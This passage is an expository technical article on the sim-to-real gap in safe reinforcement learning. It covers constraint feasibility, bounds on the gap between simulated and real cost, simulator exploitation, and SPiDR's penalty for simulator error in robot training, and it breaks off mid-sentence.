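# The sim-to-real gap and the feasibility of safety constraints in reinforcement learning

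## What it means for a safety constraint to be feasible

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. Engineers who use this method on robots usually run the trial and error in a simulator. When safety matters, they also add a constraint that limits how much harm the finished behaviour may cause. The constraint is feasible if at least one possible behaviour satisfies it.

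No simulator matches reality exactly, so a behaviour can respect a safety limit in simulation and break it on the real machine. One remedy is to count the simulator's probable error as extra harm during training. This protects the real machine, but it also makes the limit harder to meet, and in some cases no behaviour meets it. The engineer then needs to know whether the task itself is unsafe or the simulator is too inaccurate to show that it is safe.

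### A race car with a budget

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), named after its training method, "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", trained a policy for a small remote-controlled race car in simulation and then ran it on real hardware. The car has to reach a goal in a rectangular arena without hitting three obstacles. At each time step, it has a state (its position, heading and velocity) and receives an action (steering and throttle). A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

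Each step has a reward and a separate cost. The reward is how much closer the car has moved to the goal, plus a bonus once it is nearly there, minus small penalties for large or jerky control inputs. The cost measures unsafe events. It is 1 when the car is outside the arena and equals the car's kinetic energy when the car is inside an obstacle's radius, so a fast crash has a higher cost than a soft touch.

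The safety constraint limits the total cost that a policy runs up on average:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here c_t is the cost at step t and d is the budget, the most total cost a policy may incur. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 100 counts for about 37% of the same cost at step 0, and a car that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Maximising expected total reward J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) uses the same form for physical systems in general, where the cost might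 track temperatures, contact forces or a minimum battery level.

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and the feasible set contains all such policies:

$$\Pi_{\text{feasible}} = \{\pi \in \Pi : C(\pi) \le d\}$$

where Π is the set of policies under consideration. The reward does not appear in this definition. A car that starts at rest inside the arena and never moves has no kinetic energy and never leaves, so its cost is zero and it is feasible for any budget. It is also useless. Feasibility is only the first requirement, and a problem can pass it with nothing better than a parked car.

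A safety constraint is infeasible when no policy satisfies it. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) expresses this in terms of occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The problem is infeasible when no occupancy measure satisfies both the dynamics and the specification.

A trained policy that violates its constraint does not prove that the feasible set is empty, because another policy may satisfy the constraint. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) shows this with a vehicle that has to brake in an emergency. After 50 training steps, the policy reached states where it violated its constraint. After 10,000 steps under the same constraint, the trajectory stayed within the limits, so safe policies existed and the early failure came from incomplete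 training.

The constraint also limits only the average cost, so a feasible policy can still have some bad episodes. Suppose the budget is 5 and a policy has a serious crash in 4% of episodes, each at a discounted cost of 100, with no other costs. Its expected cost is 4, so it is feasible despite the crashes. The budget does limit how often such episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, the probability that a feasible policy's episode costs at least k times the budget is at most 1/k. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter alternative, in which the total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1. In most of the work on simulators, "safe" has the weaker, average meaning.

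### Simulators and their errors

A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, and Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect than real experience. But every simulator uses approximations. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) consider perfect fidelity impractical for realistic robots because of effects such as friction, noise and sensor delay.

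The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator's next-state probabilities and those of the real environment. If the real car and the simulated car start in the same state and receive the same throttle command, they end up in somewhat different places. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly for the drop in a policy's performance, which it attributes to mismatches in observations, actions and rewards as well as in next states. The narrower definition suits the race car because As and colleagues use the same cost function in simulation and in reality, so only the states that the car passes through differ.

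Some of this error comes from equations that have the right form but contain a wrong parameter, such as the car's mass or the floor's friction. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that such errors alter accelerations and the outcome of contacts. It lists overshoot and unexpected slip among the symptoms of wrong dynamics, and suggests replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware to find the mismatch. Measuring the parameter more accurately removes this kind of error.

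Structural error is harder to remove, because no choice of parameter values makes the equations right. As and colleagues trained the simulated race car with a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel, and their version left out the forces between tyre and ground. They then tested the policies in a second simulator that included tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues note that system identification, the practice of fitting a simulator's parameters to real measurements, may not work when the model's basic assumptions are false, for example when a simulator treats a flexible body as rigid.

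The standard response to uncertain parameters is domain randomisation. The designer picks a range for each doubtful quantity, draws many parameter settings at random, and trains one policy across all the resulting simulators. If ξ stands for one setting and μ for the distribution that supplies it, the constraint becomes an average over simulators:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d$$

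A policy that works across many friction values has a fair chance of working at the true one. But a policy can meet a cost budget only on average. Costs of 2 in one simulator and 14 in another average to 8, which is within a budget of 10, even though the second simulator may be the accurate one. Randomizing parameters also doesn't correct structural error, because every draw uses the same faulty equations. When As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policies still broke the constraint in the simulator with tyre forces. This result covers only one task and one parameter, but it is what one would expect if no draw could reproduce the missing physics.

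This matters most in zero-shot transfer, where the designer deploys a policy in reality without any real-world data from that policy. The first real run has to be safe, and the evidence for its safety has to come from the simulator.

### The simulated, penalised and real problems

The same policy now faces three versions of the constraint:

$$C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \le d \qquad\qquad C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) \le d \qquad\qquad C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le d$$

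In the simulated problem, the policy runs in the randomised simulators and incurs the ordinary cost. In the penalised problem, it runs in the same simulators, but the designer adds a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to a weight λ times an estimate of the simulator's error at that state and action. In the real problem, the policy runs in the real environment and incurs the ordinary cost. All three problems have the same budget d.

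The real constraint is what matters, but nobody can evaluate it from simulation alone, so the penalised constraint stands in for it. Since the penalty is never negative, C_pen(π) is at least C_sim(π), and every policy that satisfies the penalised constraint also satisfies the simulated one. The simulated and real feasible sets have no such fixed relation, because a simulator can err in either direction.

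What the designer wants is a penalty large enough that

$$C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) \ge C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

If this holds, any policy with C_pen(π) ≤ d also has C_real(π) ≤ d, so the penalised feasible set lies inside the real one. A policy that meets the penalised constraint is therefore safe in reality. Assuming the penalty covers the true worst-case error, As and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind.

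### What an empty feasible set shows

If the penalty is large enough, any policy that passes the certificate's test is safe, but some safe policies may fail it. If every policy fails, the penalised problem is infeasible, which means that no policy can be certified with this simulator and this penalty. The real problem is infeasible only if no safe policy exists, a much stronger condition that improving the simulator cannot change.

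| Penalised problem | Real problem | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Feasible | Training can return a policy. With a large enough penalty, that policy is safe in reality. |
| Infeasible | Feasible | False alarm: safe policies exist, but the simulator cannot certify any of them. |
| Infeasible | Infeasible | Correct refusal: no safe policy exists. |
| Feasible | Infeasible | Impossible when the penalty is large enough. Possible when the designer underestimates simulator error. |

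The bottom two rows never apply to the race car as described, because a parked car is always safe. Suppose instead that the car has a budget of 10 and starts out moving towards an obstacle, too close to brake in time and with no room to swerve. A crash is then certain. If its cost is more than 10, the real problem is infeasible, and it is correct for the penalised problem to be infeasible too.

If the car starts farther back, hard braking works and has a real cost of 3. The simulators differ in how well the tyres grip, so the penalty on braking is heavy. Hard braking still has the lowest total of any policy, 12, made up of a simulated cost of 4 and a penalty of 8. The penalised feasible set is therefore empty even though a safe policy exists, which is the false alarm in the second row.

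The last row is the dangerous case, because a policy passes in simulation although no policy is safe in reality. Suppose the designer estimates simulator error from the disagreement among the simulators, and all of them omit the same tyre physics. Because they agree, the penalty on hard braking is only 1, and the total of 5 passes easily. On the real floor the car skids and the cost is 15, the lowest that any policy can achieve. A milder version of this mistake can occur in the first row, where a safe policy exists but an underestimated penalty lets training settle on an unsafe one.

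A designer can determine the first column of the table from simulation alone, but not the second. If the penalised problem is infeasible, either the second or third row could apply. The designer needs outside information to tell which, such as real-world data or a human driver who has already done the task safely.

Researchers who work with other kinds of certificate draw the same distinction. Tangri and Calliess test each new policy against real data collected by an older, safe policy. They note that many candidates that fail to pass within the data limit are safe, but by too small a margin for the test to show it. Yang and colleagues distinguish the constraint a designer gives the solver from the one the real task imposes, and observe that an acceptable real action may remain after the first is broken. In their braking example, however, the vehicle still had an acceptable action when it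 broke the designed constraint, but a later violation of the real one was already inevitable. The example has no simulator error, so the broken constraint was an accurate warning, but with a poor simulator the same warning could be false.

A safety guarantee needs some prior assumption about reality. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that no policy can be certified without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. They assume a known bound on the model's error and at least one policy that stays safely under budget in every environment within that bound. As and colleagues likewise assume that their penalised problem is feasible before proving anything about its solution. Both guarantees therefore assume a non-empty feasible set, and neither establishes how often a designer will have one.

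### Two uses of the word "penalty"

So far, "penalty" has meant a term added to the cost inside the constraint, so it affects which policies are feasible. Much of the literature instead uses the word for a deduction from the reward when a policy exceeds its budget. This deduction is a way of solving a constrained problem and does not change the feasible set.

In its adaptive form the deduction uses a Lagrange multiplier, written ν here to keep it apart from λ. The training algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

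$$J(\pi) - \nu\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \nu \ge 0$$

and it raises ν while the cost is over budget and lowers ν when the cost is under. Some of the experiments by As and colleagues use both penalties at once. The penalty weight λ raises the cost of steps where the simulators disagree, and ν then sets how strongly the resulting total counts against the reward. Setting λ to zero gives back ordinary domain randomisation. Setting ν to zero and holding it there would remove the constraint from training altogether.

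Many practitioners skip the adaptation and subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this often solves a different problem from the one intended. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, but no fixed penalty of c · sin x produces it. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For c above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible objective. The example is a toy, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed weight can work in convex problems if someone knows the right value.

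Unlike the constrained problem, the fixed-penalty problem has no cost budget. It only trades cost against reward, so training can return a best compromise even when no policy satisfies the original constraint, and we can't tell from that result that the feasible set was empty.

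## Why a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe in reality

In the dangerous version of the braking example, hard braking had a cost of 4 in simulation and 15 on the real floor. Even a good simulator can produce a gap that large, because small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the total cost, and training tends to push a policy towards the states where the simulator is wrong.

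### From one wrong step to a wrong total

Take one simulator ξ and one fixed policy π. Let V(s) be the remaining cost at state s, which is the expected discounted cost that the policy would run up in the real environment if it started there. Suppose the car is in state s and takes action a. Either the real environment produces the next state s′, or the simulator produces it and the real environment takes over from then on. The difference in expected remaining cost is the one-step error:

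$$\delta_\xi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_\xi(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]$$

Here p_real and p_ξ are the next-state probabilities in reality and in the simulator. If the simulated car brakes harder than the real one and so ends up farther from the obstacle, δ is positive.

To get from one step to a whole run, imagine a series of mixed runs. Run 0 takes place entirely in reality. Run 1 takes its first step in the simulator and the rest in reality, run 2 takes its first two steps in the simulator, and so on until the whole run is simulated. Each run differs from the next in a single step, so their costs differ by the one-step error at that point, discounted for how late it comes. Adding up these differences cancels all the intermediate runs and leaves the two ends:

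$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - C_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\xi(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

This is a telescoping identity. The states and actions on the right come from the simulated run, so each error counts according to how often, and how early, the policy reaches it in the simulator. The discounted occupancy measure collects these weights and scales them to add up to 1:

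$$d_{\xi,\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

With it, the identity becomes

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - C_\xi(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[\delta_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

This is exact, but a designer with only a simulator can't compute it, because both V and the real next state are unknown. Instead of δ, As and colleagues use an upper bound with two factors.

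One factor is how far apart the distributions of simulated and real next states are. The Wasserstein distance, D_W, measures this as the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the real car always ends up 2 cm beyond the simulated one and the two are otherwise identical, D_W is 2 cm.

The other factor is how much such a displacement matters. The Lipschitz constant L_C is the largest change in remaining cost per unit of change in the state. A theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein then guarantees that the one-step error is at most L_C times D_W, in either direction. Averaging over the randomised simulators gives the bound:

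$$\Big|C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]\Big| \le \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[D_W(p_\xi, p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big]$$

In their conference slides, As and colleagues present this as an application of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how model errors affect a policy's value.

Suppose the simulated next position is wrong by 1 cm on average, and moving the car by a metre changes the remaining cost by at most 5. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the real and simulated costs can differ by up to 99 × 5 × 0.01 = 4.95. A policy with a simulated cost of 8 is within a budget of 10, but its real cost could be almost 13.

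The proof needs a finite L_C, which As and colleagues assume exists for every policy. This assumption generally fails for their own race car. A car just inside the arena has no cost at that step, while a car a millimetre farther out has a cost of 1, so the remaining cost generally jumps at the edge, and no finite L_C can account for a jump. Random variation in the car's motion smooths out the edge's effect on later steps, but not the jump in the immediate cost. The bound is a good guide to what makes the gap large, but it's hard to treat it as a literal guarantee when the cost jumps.

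The proof bounds the absolute difference between real and simulated cost, so the real cost can also be lower than the simulated one, by as much as it can be higher. If the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, a policy that passes in simulation has an extra safety margin in reality. Tangri and Calliess make a similar point about their method, which tests policies on real data: the gap makes a policy harder to certify only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that it underestimates the real cost. A designer who doesn't know the direction of the error has to assume that the real cost is higher.

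### Misplaced probability and long horizons

A second form of the bound does without the Lipschitz constant. It measures simulator error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In other words, it is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. Tangri and Calliess use this form:

$$\big|C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \le \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

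Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, ε_0 is the mismatch in starting states, and ε_T is the average mismatch per step over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation.

If γ = 0.99, the maximum cost per step is 1 and there is no mismatch at the start, the total discounted cost is between 0 and 100. If the simulator also puts one thousandth of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, the bound on the gap between real and simulated cost is 100 × 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 9.9. With a budget of 10, the bound guarantees that a policy is safe in reality only if its simulated cost is 0.1 or less.

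The bound has two factors of 1/(1 − γ) because a longer task has more steps at which the simulated and real runs can diverge, and more time to accumulate cost after they do. An error in the starting state can happen only once, so a starting mismatch of 0.001 adds just 0.1 to the bound.

With the same mismatch of 0.001 per step, the bound is 0.9% of the maximum cost at γ = 0.9 and 9.9% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, where the effective horizon is about a thousand steps, the bound is 99.9%, so the designer can infer almost nothing about the real cost from the simulated cost.

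For physical machines, total variation can be large even when the simulator's error is small. If a deterministic simulator predicts that a car will stop at 1.00 m and the real car always stops at 1.01 m, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 1 cm. The total-variation form therefore suits problems with a limited number of distinct states or a lot of noise, while the Wasserstein form suits cars and robot arms, as long as small displacements have small consequences.

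### Why the bounds are often loose

The standard argument counts the same probability more than once. It assumes the simulator can misplace an additional share of the probability at every step, even after the simulated and real runs have diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the misplaced total soon exceeds 1, the largest possible probability.

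They instead track the overlap between the two distributions. If the mismatch is at most ε in every state, at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^t remains after t steps. Only the rest can produce a difference in cost. When both environments have the same cost function, this gives

$$\big|C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \le c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

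For γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Mismatch per step | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The standard bound of 990 is useless because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 100. The improved bound never exceeds 100, but it requires the mismatch between simulation and reality to be small in every state, whereas Tangri and Calliess require it to be small only on average.

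No general bound under the same conditions can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, because their two-state example reaches it exactly. Translated from rewards into costs, the example has one safe state and one state with a cost of 1 at every step. The machine stays in the safe state in the simulator, but in reality it moves to the costly state with probability ε at each step and then never leaves.

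Most tasks are more forgiving than this. A car that leaves the arena can often drive back in. If no single slip can change the remaining cost by more than 5, instead of 100, the same argument with a mismatch of 0.001 gives a bound of 99 × 0.001 × 5, or about 0.5 instead of 9.9. The errors may also partly cancel, because the simulator can be too optimistic in some states and too pessimistic in others, but the bounds add them up as if they all had the same sign.

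A general bound can be too loose to be useful, as in IcyLake, one of Tangri and Calliess's test problems. An agent crosses a small frozen grid, with a cost of 1 for each icy tile it steps on and a cost limit of 1.4. A move succeeds with probability 0.5 in the simulator and with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 in the environment that stands in for reality. If that probability is 0.35, the mismatch can reach 0.15 per step. The standard bound is then 1,485 and Lobel and Parr's is about 94, so neither could certify that a policy meets the limit of 1.4. A policy may still be safe, but a designer who wants a usable safety margin needs to know more about the task than the size of the simulator's error.

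### Why averaging over simulators leaves the error in place

The telescoping identity holds for each randomised simulator separately, so the error of their average cost is the average of their errors. Some of this error cancels if certain simulators overestimate the real cost and others underestimate it. If they all underestimate it because they leave out the same effect, none of the error cancels. Drawing a thousand simulators instead of ten estimates the average simulated cost more precisely, but that average may still be far from the real cost.

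A policy can also be unsafe in reality even when every simulator used to train it closely matches reality. For example, As and colleagues construct a two-action problem in which the trained policy is unsafe however close the simulators are to reality.

They also measured the underestimation in six simulated tasks: the race car, a small robot that has to avoid hazards, a pole balanced on a cart, and three walking or running robots. A second simulator with different physics stood in for reality. For the race car, this was the simulator with tyre forces. In the other five tasks, the second simulator changed physical quantities that were fixed in training. For example, the four-legged robot trained at a single floor friction and was tested on more slippery floors, some far more so. The cart's pole, which had one length in training, was tested at a range of lengths.

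As and colleagues then subtracted each policy's average cost in training from its cost in the test. In all six tasks, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation had a higher cost in the test than in training, and the gap was larger than for policies trained with the researchers' penalty. The policies trained with ordinary randomisation broke the constraint both in the test and on two physical robots. As and colleagues built the mismatch into the simulated tasks on purpose, so the result shows what happens when randomisation misses something important, but not how often designers miss something important.

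Reward and safety usually compete, so a policy that maximises reward tends to use up its whole cost budget. Even a modest underestimate of cost in simulation can then make the policy unsafe in reality. If the budget is 10 and the simulated cost is 9.9, an underestimate of 0.2 means the real cost is 10.1.

The race car still broke its constraint when As and colleagues randomised the throttle parameter over the widest range they tried. This parameter controls how fast the car can drive, so a wider range adds slow, easy cars along with fast, dangerous ones, and the average cost in training may not rise much. They accept that more variety can improve safety in general, but argue that a guarantee also needs deliberate pessimism.

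### How maximising reward leads to simulator errors

So far the policy has been fixed, but training changes it and its occupancy measure, so the average error in the bound depends on what the policy learns to do. Suppose a simulator is exact everywhere except at one manoeuvre, where the mismatch is 0.1. A policy that spends 1% of its discounted time on that manoeuvre has an average mismatch of 0.001 and a standard bound of 9.9. If training raises the share to 20%, the bound rises to 198, which is too large to limit anything on this scale, even though the simulator is as accurate as before.

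Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call the resulting failure simulator exploitation. A model may be 99% accurate on average, they note, and still fail on one transition that a policy can learn to visit again and again. They therefore judge a simulator by its worst case over policies:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M})\big|$$

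where V_π(M) is the policy's expected total reward in the real environment M, and the second term is its value in the simulator. They also prove that the search for this worst policy corresponds to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's one-step error. The methods that are good at finding rewarding behaviour are therefore also good at finding a simulator's mistakes.

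Normal training rewards simulator errors only indirectly, because favourable errors look like good performance. Suppose a designer has 100 candidate policies, each with a real cost of 12, and the simulator's errors spread their simulated costs evenly between 8 and 16, so that it is right on average. About 25 policies meet a budget of 10 because the simulator happens to underestimate their costs, but all of them are unsafe.

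The clearest recent measurements come from Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They worked with a robot arm and a multi-fingered hand on eight tasks. For each task, they first trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations on the real robot. They then improved it in simulation with FPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding success and letting the policy move as far from the demonstrations as it liked. These are the success rates, in per cent:

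| Task | Real robot, before FPO | Simulation, after FPO | Real robot, after FPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle grasp | 91.7 | 83.8 | 50.0 |
| Cup grasp | 46.7 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| Cube pinch | 30.0 | 93.7 | 35.0 |
| Lightbulb screw | 50.0 | 99.8 | 37.5 |
| Dishrack place | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Credit card pick | 10.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Ball pour | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soccer push | 13.3 | 91.1 | 20.0 |
| Average | 37.8 | 61.8 | 17.8 |

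Training raised the average from 1.8% to 61.8% in simulation but cut it by more than half on the real robot. Some of the new behaviour worked only in the simulator. In the soccer task, the hand learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball using contact forces that the simulator modelled incorrectly. In the lightbulb task, the hand twisted so hard that it pulled the real stand off the table. In the credit card task, it learned to swipe the card off the shelf.

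Yu and colleagues had randomised the objects' size, mass, friction and position and added random pushes, so this is also evidence that ordinary randomisation does not prevent exploitation. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, so the individual percentages are rough. But for most tasks the starting conditions were at least as varied in simulation as in reality, so harder real tests probably don't explain the drop.

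Yu and colleagues also give a five-state example of why more training can't fix this. The shortest route to the goal in the simulator passes through a state from which the real robot can't recover, so the best possible policy in simulation takes that route and fails completely in reality.

The experiments measured success and had no cost budget. A budget would have helped with some of these failures. The hand hits the table in simulation too, so a cost on hard impacts would have discouraged that behaviour during training. But if the simulated lightbulb stand can't come loose, the cost for pulling it off the table is always zero, and the constraint does nothing to stop the policy from learning to do it.

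## Adding a penalty for simulator error to the constraint

When a simulator can't reproduce a danger, the designer can still penalize the policy for entering states where the simulator is unreliable. SPiDR uses such a penalty, and the cost bound determines how large it must be.

### From the cost bound to a penalised cost

By the Wasserstein bound, the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus γL_C/(1 − γ) times the average simulator error along the simulated run. The simulated cost is itself an average along the same run, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so the two parts combine:

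$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\xi,\pi}}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma L_C\, D_W(p_\xi, p_{\text{real}})(s,a)\Big]$$

The square brackets now contain a cost for a single step. The error D_W differs from one simulator to the next, so As and colleagues replace it with the largest error of any simulator in the randomised range Ξ. One formula then covers them all:

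$$e(s,a) = \max_{\xi\in\Xi} D_W(p_\xi, p_{\text{real}})(s,a), \qquad c_{\text{pen}}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L_C\, e(s,a)$$

The proof that this penalty is large enough takes one line. For any policy π,

$$C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_{\xi,\pi}}[e] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[D_W(p_\xi,p_{\text{real}})\big] \;\ge\; C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

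The first inequality holds because the largest error is at least as big as any single simulator's error, and the second is the cost bound. So if C_pen(π) ≤ d, then C_real(π) ≤ d.

As and colleagues state their safety theorem for the solution of the penalised problem, but their argument doesn't depend on the reward. A half-trained policy is therefore also safe if its penalised cost is within the budget.

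In the earlier example, the error is 1 cm and the remaining cost changes by at most 5 per metre, so the penalty is 0.99 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.0495 per step, or 4.95 over the whole run. With a budget of 10, a policy passes only if its simulated cost is 5.05 or less.

The theorem assumes that some policy meets the penalised constraint, but in practice there may be none. According to As and colleagues, the only remedies are then a better simulator or safe learning on the real system. When Tangri and Calliess ran SPiDR on the IcyLake grid, no policy met the cost limit at the standard starting value for the penalty weight, so they had to start from a much smaller one.

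### An extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)

As and colleagues write the penalty as γL_C/(1 − γ) times the error, whereas the derivation above multiplies the error by γL_C. The difference comes from the scale on which they measure costs.

Some authors multiply every discounted total by 1 − γ, so that a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1 instead of 100. This shrinks the remaining cost V and its Lipschitz constant L_C by the same factor, so γL_C/(1 − γ) on the smaller scale equals γL_C on the original scale. The budget must also shrink, from 10 to 0.1. As and colleagues define cost as an ordinary discounted sum, but they treat it as an average on the smaller scale when they add the penalty to the step cost.

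A designer who applies the printed formula to ordinary discounted costs therefore adds a penalty that is 1/(1 − γ) times too large. The result is still safe, since a larger penalty only raises C_pen. But at γ = 0.99, the total penalty rises from 4.95 to 495. If the simulator is off by 1 cm everywhere, every policy then exceeds a budget of 10, including policies that the correct penalty would accept. The extra factor did no harm in SPiDR's experiments, because the researchers chose the penalty's overall weight by trial and error.

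The factor 1/(1 − γ) does belong in other penalties. If the designer measures error by total variation, the bound that Tangri and Calliess use becomes a penalty of γc_max/(1 − γ) times the misplaced probability at each step. The factor is needed because misplaced probability can lead to a whole run at maximum cost, and the discounted length of that run is 1/(1 − γ). The Lipschitz constant already includes such long-run effects, so the Wasserstein penalty doesn't need the factor. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) also use a penalty weight that contains γ/(1 − γ), on ordinary discounted costs, and they build it from the maximum cost of a step.

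### Estimating the error from disagreement

The designer can't compute the exact penalty, because L_C and e(s,a) both depend on the real environment. Earlier work on penalties had the same difficulty. *MOPO* (2020) trains a policy on a fixed dataset and subtracts a penalty for model error from the reward. Its theory assumes an oracle that gives an upper bound on the error, but its implementation uses a heuristic instead.

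SPiDR's substitute is the disagreement among randomised simulators. The training loop works as follows:

1. Draw N parameter settings at random. Each gives one simulator in which the policy will act. For each of these, draw n more settings to form an ensemble.
2. In each acting simulator, let the policy choose an action, and record the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Give every member of the ensemble the same state and action, and collect the n next states that they produce.
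4. Compute the variance of those next states, multiply it by λ, and add it to the recorded cost.
5. Continue the run from the acting simulator's next state, and discard the ensemble's.
6. Pass the recorded runs to any algorithm that trains policies under a cost constraint.

Steps 3 and 4 are the main additions to ordinary domain randomisation. The ensemble predicts only one step ahead, so it takes little compute. As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 members on three simulated walking and running robots. An ensemble of one has no variance and so no penalty. With 8 or more members, the policies stayed within budget in all three tasks, and up to 32 members added little to the training time.

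The policy doesn't take the penalty as an input, so it can act on less information than the ensemble uses. In one test, the policy received only small grey images of a cart and pole, while the training code computed the ensemble's disagreement from the simulator's exact state.

The variance adds up over the components of the state:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j})$$

where s_{i,j} is component j of the next state from ensemble member i. Suppose the car brakes, its state consists only of position and speed, and four simulators predict the following:

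| Simulator | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

The position variance is (0.02² + 0 + 0 + 0.02²)/4 = 0.0002, and the speed variance is (0.1² + 0 + 0 + 0.1²)/4 = 0.005, so v = 0.0052. With λ = 45, a value that As and colleagues used on the real car, the penalty is 45 × 0.0052 = 0.234, compared with a cost of 1 for a step outside the arena. Twenty steps with this penalty at the start of a run would add about 4.3 to the discounted total.

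Nearly all of this penalty comes from speed, but only because of the units. If the designer measured position in centimetres, its variance would be 2 instead of 0.0002 and would dominate the sum. The choice of units therefore determines which errors the policy learns to avoid.

Variance is also a squared quantity, while the error it stands in for is a distance. If the simulators' predictions move ten times closer together, v falls by a factor of 100. If the true error falls only tenfold, a weight that is right for large disagreements makes the penalty too small for small ones. Wendl and colleagues instead penalise the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the disagreement.

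If the simulators include random noise, v also includes that noise. Eight identical simulators with noisy motion would produce a penalty even if they were perfectly accurate. The extra penalty makes the constraint stricter than necessary but not less safe.

### What the variance estimate assumes

As and colleagues support the estimate with a theorem, which they present as theoretical intuition for the design. With probability at least 1 − α,

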